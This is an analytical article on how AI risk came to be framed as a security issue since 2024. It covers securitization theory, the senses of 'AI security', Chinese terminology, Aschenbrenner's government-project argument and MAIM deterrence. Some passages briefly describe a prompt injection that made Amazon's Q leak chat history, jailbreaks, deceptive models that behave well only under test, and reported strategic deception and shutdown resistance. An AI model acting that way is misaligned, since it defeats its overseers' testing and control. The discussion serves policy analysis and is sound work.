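# The security framing and securitization of AI risk since 2024

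## Securitization theory and the kinds of AI risk

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a grave threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations coined the word at the end of the Cold War and have since applied it to migration, religion, epidemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Since 2024 governments and AI companies have increasingly described the risks of AI in the language of security, where earlier they spoke mostly of safety. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Companies write about stolen models, rival states and insider threats. Securitization theory helps assess how much this change of words matters because it studies what happens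 when someone in authority calls something a security problem.

### The Copenhagen School's account

The standard statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. The name "Copenhagen School" comes from the city where the three worked together at a peace research institute. Their book grew out of a dispute in security studies between scholars who wanted to limit the field to military force and others who wanted to extend it to poverty, the environment and human rights. Wæver thought that the second group was adding issues without examining what "security" meant. He asked how an issue becomes a security problem.

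In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argues that "security" is a speech act. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences carry out an action instead of describing one. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, gets married by saying it. *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, also gives Austin's example of a man who leaves his watch to his brother in a will. On Wæver's account, a minister who calls something a matter of security claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

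The 1998 book sorts issues into three positions. Some lie outside politics because hardly anyone thinks the government should deal with them. Others are political, which means officials debate them in public, spend money on them and make rules about them. A securitized issue has moved beyond ordinary politics, and its urgency becomes a reason for breaking the usual rules. An issue's position need not match the size of the harm. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill far more people every year, yet most societies accept them as given, while governments have responded to terrorism since 2001 with surveillance and war.

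Securitization happens in steps. A *securitizing actor*, usually a person or body with authority, declares that something threatens the survival of a *referent object*, which is often the state but can be an economy, a religious community or the climate. The declaration tends to describe a mortal danger, a point of no return and a way out. If an *audience* accepts the declaration, the actor can take measures that the audience would otherwise have refused.

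Until the audience accepts the argument, there is only a *securitizing move*, which can fail. According to a passage from the 1998 book quoted in *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), the argument needs to gain only enough resonance to make it possible to justify emergency measures, even if the state has not yet used them.

Calling a statement about AI a securitizing move leaves open whether the statement is true. The Copenhagen School counts the features of the threat itself, along with the speaker's standing, among the conditions that help a move succeed. A leader can more easily declare a security threat, for example, when a foreign army is at the border.

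### An example: the United States after September 11, 2001

Dück and Lucke (2019), in *Same Old (Macro-) Securitization?*, trace the American response to the attacks of September 11 through the speeches and laws of the time. Nineteen hijackers had killed 2,977 people, but the government still had to choose how to describe the attacks. It could have treated them as a crime and responded with police work and trials. Buzan has pointed out that an open society would then have had to accept some disruption and some deaths to keep its freedom.

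President George W. Bush treated the September 11 attacks as an act of war. At Camp David on September 15, 2001, he declared that the country was at war, and in October he spoke of a first battle in a long series. Bush and his cabinet were the securitizing actors, and the threat was terrorists who, Bush said, were in more than 60 countries. The referent object was at first America, though Secretary of State Colin Powell was soon describing a threat to civilization. These statements were a securitizing move, which Congress accepted when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act by an overwhelming majority. Bush signed the act on October 26, three days after its introduction in the House of Representatives. It widened surveillance, tightened border controls and gave the intelligence agencies more authority. The government later set up a Department of Homeland Security, which employed 240,000 people by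 2016.

Congress passed the act by an ordinary vote, which fits badly with the idea that securitization moves an issue outside normal politics. Dück and Lucke reply that emergency measures can also pass through a legislature, and that such a law can be recognised by content nobody could have imagined without the exceptional threat. They call the result institutionalisation. This correction is useful because laws and departments outlast the mood that produced them. But it also makes "outside normal politics" harder to check, because the analyst must judge what the legislature would have done without the threat.

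### Why Wæver usually prefers desecuritization

Desecuritization means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary political argument and rule-making. Wæver put the aim as "less security, more politics!" He uses "security" to mean facing a threat and having mounted a defence, and "insecurity" to mean facing the same threat without one. He considers it better to face no such threat and so not to think about security at all.

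He worries largely about power. Whoever governs decides what counts as a security problem, so officials can use the label to take over an issue or shut down an argument, and their opponents can't stop them from changing the rules halfway through. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a security problem. West German détente policy tried to lower the stakes by removing some of the threats those governments used as excuses. In 1989 the label stopped working altogether, because nobody inside the ruling elites would invoke it any more.

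Wæver's discussion of the environment bears more closely on AI. The field of security developed around conflicts in which one state tries to impose its will on another. Drawing on Buzan, Richard Moss and Daniel Deudney, Wæver doubts that the field's habits of thought suit a problem like pollution, which nobody intends. People who think in security terms look to a centralized state for the remedy, even where changing what producers and consumers pay might do more. They also divide the world into us and them and look abroad for the source of the danger, which draws attention away from their own country's share in it.

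Alarm often works, however. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts, President Harry Truman and the diplomat Dean Acheson won money for Greece and Türkiye, and then for the Marshall Plan, by appealing to fear of communism. That emphasis on a global communist threat also fuelled Senator Joseph McCarthy's Red Scare, which targeted members of Truman's own administration. According to Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, as summarized by Baele and Thomson, treating the disease as a security issue similarly raised awareness and unlocked resources, but it favoured national responses over international cooperation and shifted the work from civil society towards military and intelligence organizations with the power to override patients' liberties. The balance of benefits and harms can vary, though. When Barack Obama made Ebola a national security priority in 2014, the measure he announced was a military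 command centre in Liberia that would supply logistics and engineering.

Some scholars think that the Copenhagen School exaggerates the harm of securitization, and Rita Floyd has tried to state the conditions under which it would be morally right. Wæver preferred desecuritization only other things being equal. The sensible reading is that this preference puts the burden of proof on whoever calls an issue a security matter.

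### Objections, and the Paris School

Critics have found the audience to be the weakest part of the model. Securitization requires the audience's assent, yet Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote little about who belongs to it or how an observer could tell whether it has assented. A change of policy might be a sign, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences with different opinions. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but obtained Parliament's agreement. Paul Roe's study of the case distinguishes the moral support Blair lacked from the formal mandate he obtained. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, who discuss Roe's study, recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act. With AI this may well be a legislature, an agency head or an allied government, and the public may have little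 part in the decision.

Securitization theory's emphasis on speech causes problems. The article *WMD, WMD, WMD* identifies a tension in the 1998 book between acts that are complete once the words are spoken, such as naming a ship, and attempts to persuade, which succeed only if listeners are convinced. Austin had distinguished the two. If the utterance is enough, the theory doesn't need an audience, but if the audience decides, the utterance is only an argument like any other. Lene Hansen also argued that some people in danger cannot safely speak about it, so a study of speeches will miss them.

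Didier Bigo and others, often known as the Paris School, start from the routine work of security professionals. Police officers, border guards and intelligence officers share databases, methods and a sense of what is dangerous. Bigo argues that through this shared work they have placed migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking on a single "security continuum" and treat all four as security matters, at the expense of other views, such as one that starts from social inequality. This can happen without anyone declaring an emergency. Tugba Basaran's research on airport waiting zones found that quite ordinary laws can create arrangements that look exceptional. The professionals' authority rests on the belief that they know more about the threat than outsiders do, which outsiders can seldom test when the evidence is secret.

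This approach avoids the problem of audience acceptance, but Baele and Thomson report the complaint that securitization has become a catch-all, now that scholars apply it to images and databases as well as speeches. It still makes sense to use both approaches for AI because they identify different events. Renaming an institute is an act of speech, while which agency's staff test a model and who may read the results are matters of routine practice that can change without anyone giving a speech.

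### Macrosecuritization

Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity or civilization. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) to describe securitization above the level at which states and similar groups treat one another as threats. The Cold War is the usual example. Dück and Lucke compare a macrosecuritization to an umbrella under which governments fit their local problems. Its vagueness makes this easier. France, for example, opposed the Iraq war in 2003, but President François Hollande called the Paris attacks of November 2015 acts of war and declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. A macrosecuritization can also break down, for instance if governments begin to suspect that the common cause mainly serves one of them.

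Warnings about AI often invoke humanity, the most ambitious referent object. Nathan Sears, who also studied why securitization in humanity's name has so often failed, proposed treating threats to human survival as "existential security". Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are wary because somebody has to speak for humanity, and they expect that it would be a global security elite working within the existing hierarchy of states. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and close, from risks, which are conditions that might make later harm possible. A security policy against every such condition has no obvious limit.

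### The kinds of AI risk

AI can do harm in several ways, and only some of them involve an enemy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the then-common division of these dangers into misuse and accidents left out a large class of harms, which they called structural.

*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as when a fraudster fakes a voice or an attacker turns a drone into a bomb. The natural remedies are to keep the technology from such people and to punish those who get hold of it.

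An *accident* happens when a system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. *Misalignment* is a distinct kind of accident in which an AI system pursues ends or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend, even though it may be very good at what it is doing. Misalignment arises from how developers make these systems. As HSToday explains, they do not program a modern system's strategies directly. The system develops its own to complete an objective, which it may have learned wrongly or its developers may have specified badly.

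*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is the most discussed cause, but people could also lose control if a thief set a stolen model running, or if an institution handed decisions to AI one by one until it had no practical way to take them back.

*Structural risk* is harm that arises from the incentives and institutions around AI, without any single culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with the railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and helped cause a war that most of them saw as defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure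 to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider the cause of a danger structural if the danger would be much the same had one person behaved differently.

Real cases mix these kinds. Investigators found that the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. It is debatable whether this was an accident. One commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligence somewhere between accident and misuse. Another, the AI safety researcher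 Rohin Shah, observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and would keep "structural" for cases where no particular person or organization was in the wrong. The labels are best read as referring to different causes, several of which may contribute to one event.

If Wæver is right that security is about contests of will, security language should suit misuse best, because misuse has a culprit and governments have long experience of keeping weapons from enemies. It should suit structural risk worst, since the usual response to a rival is to get ahead, and racing is part of the problem. How well it suits misalignment depends on how misalignment is described. An engineering fault resembles pollution, which involves no contest of will, but security officers know how to handle an untrustworthy agent inside the organization. These expectations come from the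 theory, and the record since 2024 may not match them.

### Five questions to put to a case

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking of any security claim who is to be protected, from what, and by whom. The arguments about audiences and routine practices are reasons to add a few more questions.

1. **Who speaks?** A minister, an intelligence agency and a company with a product to sell have different standing and different interests. Officials who change a practice without announcing it count as well.
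2. **What is the threat?** The answer should name the kind of risk, because "AI security" has several senses and a speaker can slide from one to another.
3. **What needs protection?** It may be a state, a company's technology or humanity. Two speakers can describe the same danger and disagree about this.
4. **Who must accept?** The audience to look for is the one whose consent lets the actor proceed, which may be quite small.
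5. **What measures follow?** If nothing changes but the vocabulary, there has been a move and no more. If budgets, secrecy or legal powers change, the test is whether the same step would have been possible without the threat.

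## What people mean by "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" now has at least six meanings, up from roughly one a decade ago. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues recount in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that researchers then worked mainly on inputs that fool machine-learning programs, such as a slightly altered image that a classifier mislabels. The phrase spread to other concerns once language models could write code and act with some independence. Its meanings differ in what needs protection and in who or what threatens it.

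### Six senses

The oldest sense of "AI security" is *protecting AI systems from attack*. The AI system is software that somebody wants to fool, spy on or break. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) mentions an attack on Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses. A researcher showed that instructions planted in material the assistant read could make it produce a link that, when clicked, would send the chat history to the attacker. Planting instructions in this way is called prompt injection.

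*Protecting model weights from theft* treats the model as a valuable secret, since anyone who copies the weights can run it. RAND, an American research institute, grades a company's defences by the strength of the attacker they could stop. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could hold off highly sophisticated attackers within two or three years with their own money, but would need at least five years and the government's help to hold off a state with a billion-dollar budget.

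*Preventing misuse* means stopping people from using a model to cause harm, for example by making a weapon or breaking into a network. The British government gave its AI Safety Institute this kind of remit when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the remit covers harms with a "clear perpetrator", such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

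*Defending against AI systems that act against their operators* treats the AI system itself as the intruder. Gekker and colleagues want developers to plan for the possibility that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, will attack the computers it runs on. They also want mechanisms that provably block certain actions, such as sending data out without permission.

People who speak of *AI as an instrument of national power* want to protect a country's position. A rival can threaten that position by building better AI, without stealing or attacking anything. The Center for AI Policy describes American policymakers who want the United States to have superior AI and to stop China from "catching up". Export controls on chips serve this aim.

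Lastly, some people use *security as a near-synonym of safety*. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the networking company Cisco, defines security as protecting AI systems from unauthorized use and tampering and keeping people accountable for them. It defines safety as helping the systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. The report still shortens the name of the combined framework to "AI Security Framework", although the framework includes 25 categories of harmful content.

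### How researchers draw the line

Qi and colleagues compare safety and security on four points, including their aims and threat models. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, while security work tries to stop outsiders from harming or exploiting the system. Security specialists assume an intelligent attacker, while safety specialists mostly assume accidents.

These assumptions lead to different mathematics, which is the third point. Let L(θ, x) measure how badly a model with settings θ does on an input x. Work on accidents usually tries to make the average loss small over the inputs that the model is likely to meet:

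minimize over θ: the average of L(θ, x)

Work on attacks tries to make the loss small even for the worst input that an attacker could find:

minimize over θ: the maximum over x of L(θ, x)

A fault that happens by chance once in a million uses hardly changes average performance, but an attacker who finds the right input can trigger it every time. So a filter that catches most bad requests is useful against accidents, but security researchers tend to dismiss a defence once a single attack designed for it succeeds.

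The fourth point is governance and liability. Airports have separate staff and rules for maintaining aircraft and for screening passengers. Research funders also separate safety from security. A US National Science Foundation safety programme excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, which the Pentagon's research agency funded elsewhere. In American law, the label could affect who pays for a harm. A company that released a model with no guardrails might be liable for the damage, but if it followed best practice and users bypassed the guardrails, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The law here is unsettled, but developers still have an interest in describing failures as attacks.

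*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by the Ohio State University computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), proposes a simpler rule that sorts risks by whether someone intends harm. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise might garble. She can attach a checksum, a number computed from the text, which Bob can recompute to see whether it still matches. A checksum doesn't stop Eve, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against her. Safety means protecting against the noise, and security means protecting against Eve. A self-driving car can therefore be safe in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system that nobody can break into may still give biased advice. The paper classes misaligned objectives as a safety problem and prompt injection as a security problem.

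Gekker and colleagues draw no such line. They define AI security as the field where cybersecurity and AI meet, and include protecting weights, judging whether models make cyberattacks easier, using AI for defence and containing malicious AI agents. They note that some people now extend the term to AI's broader role in national security strategy, but say this is not their primary scope. That boundary is hard to maintain, since the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. The paper discloses that several authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and a wide definition of the field enlarges their market.

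Misuse, the sense that matters most to the British government, fits these definitions badly. If a criminal gets malicious code from a model with no guardrails, the harm falls on the outside world, which makes it a safety matter by the aim that Qi and colleagues describe. Sorting by intent would make it a security matter, yet the formal definition that Lin and colleagues give covers attacks on a system's own data, algorithms or operations, and this criminal has attacked none of them. Gekker and colleagues' definition includes help with cyberattacks but does not mention biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which Lin and colleagues discuss, counts malicious use under safety, whereas the British government, within weeks of that report, counted it under security.

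### Two hard cases for the adversary rule

Many people use the rule of thumb that safety concerns accidents and security concerns adversaries. By this rule, a burst tyre is clearly a safety problem and a stolen password a security problem, but a jailbroken model or a deceptive one is harder to classify.

A user jailbreaks a model by wording a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Critics of jailbreak research point out that a jailbroken model's bomb instructions have often been too naive to be useful, so little harm follows. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a property of the system and that breaking it is a security failure whatever the answer is worth. Practising on weak models also prepares defenders for stronger ones. That is reasonable, but the adversary here is a customer using the product through its ordinary interface, and may only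 be curious or bored. Qi and colleagues themselves place such users in a grey area and cite Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved in 2016 after the public fed it provocative messages. If the instructions do work, they hurt people outside the system, and preventing that kind of harm is the aim of safety work. Classifying the jailbreak as a security failure is correct but doesn't account for that harm.

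A deceptive model behaves well during testing and pursues a different goal in real use. No human attacker is involved, so the rule makes this a safety problem, and Qi and colleagues list "uncontrolled rogue AIs" among safety concerns. But accident-prevention methods work poorly on such a model. If it can tell tests from real use, its average performance on test inputs reveals little, because the failures will occur where nobody is measuring. The tester has to consider the worst case, as with Eve. Gekker and colleagues can therefore place malicious agents within security while staying fairly close to the word's usual meaning.

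In both cases, the source of danger adapts to the defence. A jailbreaker tries new wording, and a deceptive model may behave differently once its developers change the tests, whereas noise on a telephone line does not change when Alice adds a checksum. Whether the danger adapts is a better guide to method than whether somebody meant harm. This also qualifies Wæver's point about pollution, since a deceptive model arises just as unintentionally as pollution does but then has to be handled like an opponent.

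None of this settles what a public body should work on. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy noted that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and worried that an institute focused on perpetrators would neglect these faults. That depends on whether its staff would count a model as a perpetrator.

### One word for both

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Jonna Nyman, a scholar of Chinese security politics, kept running into this during research. In *‘China is the safest country in the world!’*, Nyman writes that people in China who were told about the project usually responded that the country is incredibly safe. Russian has a similar word, *bezopasnost*.

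Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, argues in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) that Chinese engineers know the difference between a fault and an attack, but their documents do not record it. Zhao gives the case of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could defeat that claim by getting past the check on software updates and installing a version that changes what the car perceives. If the review papers call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not for evidence about the update check. The slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" is also hard to translate when *anquan* stands for both words. For security in technical writing, Zhao proposes *anbao*, which already refers to guarding people and buildings. Statutes and standards would keep their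 official names, since Zhao accepts that established usage is the strongest objection.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the translation can change what a Chinese policy document appears to promise. Party leaders long repeated a phrase about keeping AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) concluded from the context that this phrase referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology. He wrote "safety/security" where the context left the meaning unclear. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "safety". Sheehan checked this translation against the clause's position in a part on public security, where it came after food and drug safety and biosecurity and immediately after cybersecurity.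 The control of AI-generated content had a separate section. He concluded that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public, though he could not tell which.

The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against inferring too much agreement from shared vocabulary. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Some Western analysts took it as a sign that Chinese developers shared their concern about catastrophic risks. But ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to Chinese standards that put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list of risks. There is some support for both readings. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe an official framework that covers political content, weapons, the abuse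 of openly released models and loss of control under one heading. The mention of loss of control in such a document reflects a real concern, but doesn't show how it ranks relative to censorship.

Diplomats faced this problem earlier with nuclear weapons. Qi and colleagues write that American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques, which prevent accidents, than nuclear security techniques, which might expose weaknesses in their own defences. So they had to specify which they meant when talking to countries whose languages did not distinguish the two. The United States and China face a similar choice about what to share on AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can find new pathogens or evade human control. He admits that a method of testing for a capability can be close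 to a recipe for building it. But he thinks a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

When the United States and China agreed on a dialogue in September 2026, neither government used the word "safety" or "security". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for AI-related "incidents". The official texts reproduced in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match on both points. They differ mainly in that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI", because President Trump dislikes that term. "Safety" came from the press, in the headline of Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) for the Associated Press. Xi Jinping raised the subject again two months later at a summit in Shenzhen.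 EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) described him as calling for "safety coordination" in the headline and for action on "AI security risks" in the line below, which an English-speaking reader could easily take for two proposals.

### How an argument slides

English speakers have two words and still confuse the senses. Imagine an adviser who puts the following case to a minister:

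1. Foreign intelligence services want to steal the weights of the best models, and companies cannot keep them out unaided.
2. AI security is therefore an urgent national problem.
3. The public body that tests AI models should therefore concentrate on security.
4. It should therefore stop testing for bias and unreliable behaviour, which are safety matters.

The meaning of "security" changes from line to line, though each line seems to follow from the one before. It means protecting weights in the first line, national power in the second, preventing misuse in the third, and whatever is not safety in the fourth. The evidence for the first line is fairly good, since the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI.

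Evidence of theft supports measures against theft, such as secure data centres, background checks on staff and tamper-resistant hardware. A public body that asks a model about pathogens or checks its answers for bias does not learn how securely the model's weights are stored, and cancelling the bias tests does not make the weights harder to steal.

With "security" replaced by what it stands for, the argument is that the institute should stop testing for bias because spies can steal weights, which does not follow. The adviser might add another premise, perhaps that the institute has few staff and only the government holds the classified knowledge needed to test for weapons, while universities can test for bias. That would be a respectable case for narrowing the remit, but it would depend on who can do which tests, not on the theft of weights. The minister could then weigh it against the Center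 for AI Policy's objection that looking only at misuse is like worrying about the pilot while ignoring whether the aeroplane is sound.

In securitization theory's terms, the audience has accepted one threat and the actor has used that acceptance for something else. An observer who asks only whether the minister agreed that AI is a security issue will miss this.

Confusing the two terms can also lead people to neglect security. In 2024 Qi and colleagues worried that academics would campaign for "AI safety" rules with attacks in mind, but that officials used to distinguishing safety from security would write rules that left attacks out. Something like this had happened with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already had rules for managing their risks, yet in 2014 it had to issue guidance telling manufacturers to consider cybersecurity, and legislation in 2022 made this compulsory.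 AI developers had also neglected security. In Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model, Qi and colleagues found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. Some of the later turn towards security therefore corrected this neglect.

### In defence of loose terms

Not everyone thinks the vagueness is harmful. Although it criticized the narrower British remit, the Center for AI Policy advised Americans not to waste time "debating nomenclature" as long as their own institute kept testing for both misuse and technical faults. Lin and colleagues, who want strict definitions in research, accept that using "AI safety" broadly can be useful in public debate and high-level policy. Gekker and colleagues recommend a shared glossary but warn against "premature standardization", which could suppress useful differences of approach. They add that some disputes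 over terms reflect real disagreements that a glossary will not settle.

Their own paper is a good example of how a loose definition can help. It was written by people from several organizations, including RAND, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Someone worried about Chinese spies and someone worried about rogue models can both endorse better monitoring inside an AI company without first persuading each other, whereas a strict definition might have excluded one of them.

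This defence is strongest while people are still gathering support. It weakens once they have to write a statute, a budget or a remit, because the text must include some risks and exclude others, and the members of the coalition discover what each of them meant. Researchers excluded by the National Science Foundation's definition could at least apply to the Pentagon, but when a government's only testing body defines its work to exclude a risk, there may be no other body to take it up. The American and Chinese officials who agreed on a channel for "incidents" will face the same difficulty when they must decide whether the term covers a theft of weights, a criminal's use of a model, or a model that has escaped its operators' control.

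## The argument that superintelligence is a matter of national survival

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, before China does. He predicted that the government would end up running the effort. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published the following March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agreed that superintelligence was a matter of national security but warned that a government project would invite sabotage or war. Critics have replied that talking about AI in this way could itself start the race Aschenbrenner describes.

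### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Aschenbrenner starts from the speed of progress, which the opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Developers had been raising the computing power behind their largest models by about half an order of magnitude a year, or threefold. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing, added about as much again. Together the two trends multiply to a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. His headline figure of about 100,000 fits the larger of the two levels of computer spending he discusses. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a clever high-school student. He thought another jump of that size by 2027 could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across intellectual work. Such systems could then do AI research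 themselves, and he expected superintelligence before the end of the decade.

In August 2024 Lawfare, which covers law and national security, published a critique of these dates. The critique treated the remaining technical problems as solvable, but only with new tools and more time. Events since then have fit Aschenbrenner's trend lines better, with AI agents doing a growing share of the leading companies' own research by late 2026.

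In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive in war, because he expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. He compares this lead to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, whose weapons were 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks the country leading in superintelligence might even find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines and missile launchers before they could fire. He admits that unknown frictions could slow these developments.

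Theft could wipe out such a lead. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of model weights, but in 2024 he thought protecting algorithmic secrets, the research ideas behind the next generation of models, was more urgent. He thought these secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. Thousands of people had access to them, with almost no background checks. He predicted that key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

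Chinese developers trailed American ones at the time, but this did not reassure him. He argued that China could already make adequate chips and that in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. With stolen algorithms, it could match American models and then build bigger data centres to run them.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could prevent this race. Once both governments take superintelligence seriously, each knows that a few months of secret work could leave the other permanently behind, so each is tempted to cheat and expects the other to cheat too. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. He therefore wants the democracies to secure a lead of about two years. They could use part of that time for safety,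 for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment, and could offer China a deal once China had clearly lost the race. He thinks a lead of only two months would leave them no margin for safety.

Aschenbrenner concludes from these premises in *The Project* that "some form of government AGI project" will exist by 2027 or 2028. He argues that no start-up could keep out Chinese intelligence, and he would rather trust the constitution and the military chain of command with such a weapon than a company's chief executive. He compares the change of mood he expects to March 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid-19 to shutting down within weeks. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, contrasts Aschenbrenner's professed belief in the private sector with his call for what Dubach considers the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. "Nationalization" is too strong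 a word, because Aschenbrenner expects something more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, with AI companies merging more or less voluntarily. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a forecast, but in *Parting Thoughts* he also writes that "America must lead" and dismisses an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way". Lawfare pointed out that he also had a financial interest, since he was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis. This interest doesn't make his premises false, but his conclusion depends on all of them, and he concedes that ordinary regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly.

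### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in its November 2024 annual report, which contained 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the top one was to fund a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

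In securitization theory, this was a securitizing move with Congress as its audience, because the Commission can only advise. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China. At the time, neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned much regulation of AI companies. The recommendation's wording makes racing the purpose of the programme, whereas Aschenbrenner also saw a lead as a way to gain time for safety.

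### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had recently won a defence contract. They think the Commission's plan would fail because satellites could easily spot a giant compound in the desert, and China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause and no government could check that the others had stopped.

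Their alternative is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, which they model on the Cold War nuclear stand-off. If one state sets out to build superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the system or keeps it, because keeping control would give that state overwhelming power over them. The rivals therefore have a reason to wreck the project whichever outcome they expect. The first state can foresee this, which gives it a reason not to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

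They set out the possible attacks as a ladder, from mildest to most severe:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies read developers' messages and watch their staff and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** Attackers delete code or cut off a data centre's power or cooling, and the victim can see that somebody did it.
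4. **Physical attacks.** Armed forces strike data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker hits many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would need to resort to physical attacks. Data centres are hard to defend, because burying a large one would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it. They want governments to agree not to attempt such defences, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also recommend siting data centres far from cities, making clear in advance what each step on the escalation ladder means, and allowing inspections. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site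 was following the rules.

All this depends on a government being able to distinguish a project that threatens it from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot. A mistake could lead it to attack a harmless business or miss the project it fears. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognize that deterrence requires both sides to know that the other is willing to attack, but covert sabotage, their most discreet method, does little to show this. They value it partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives the attacker cover, and a government that blames bad luck for a failed run learns nothing about its rival's willingness to attack.

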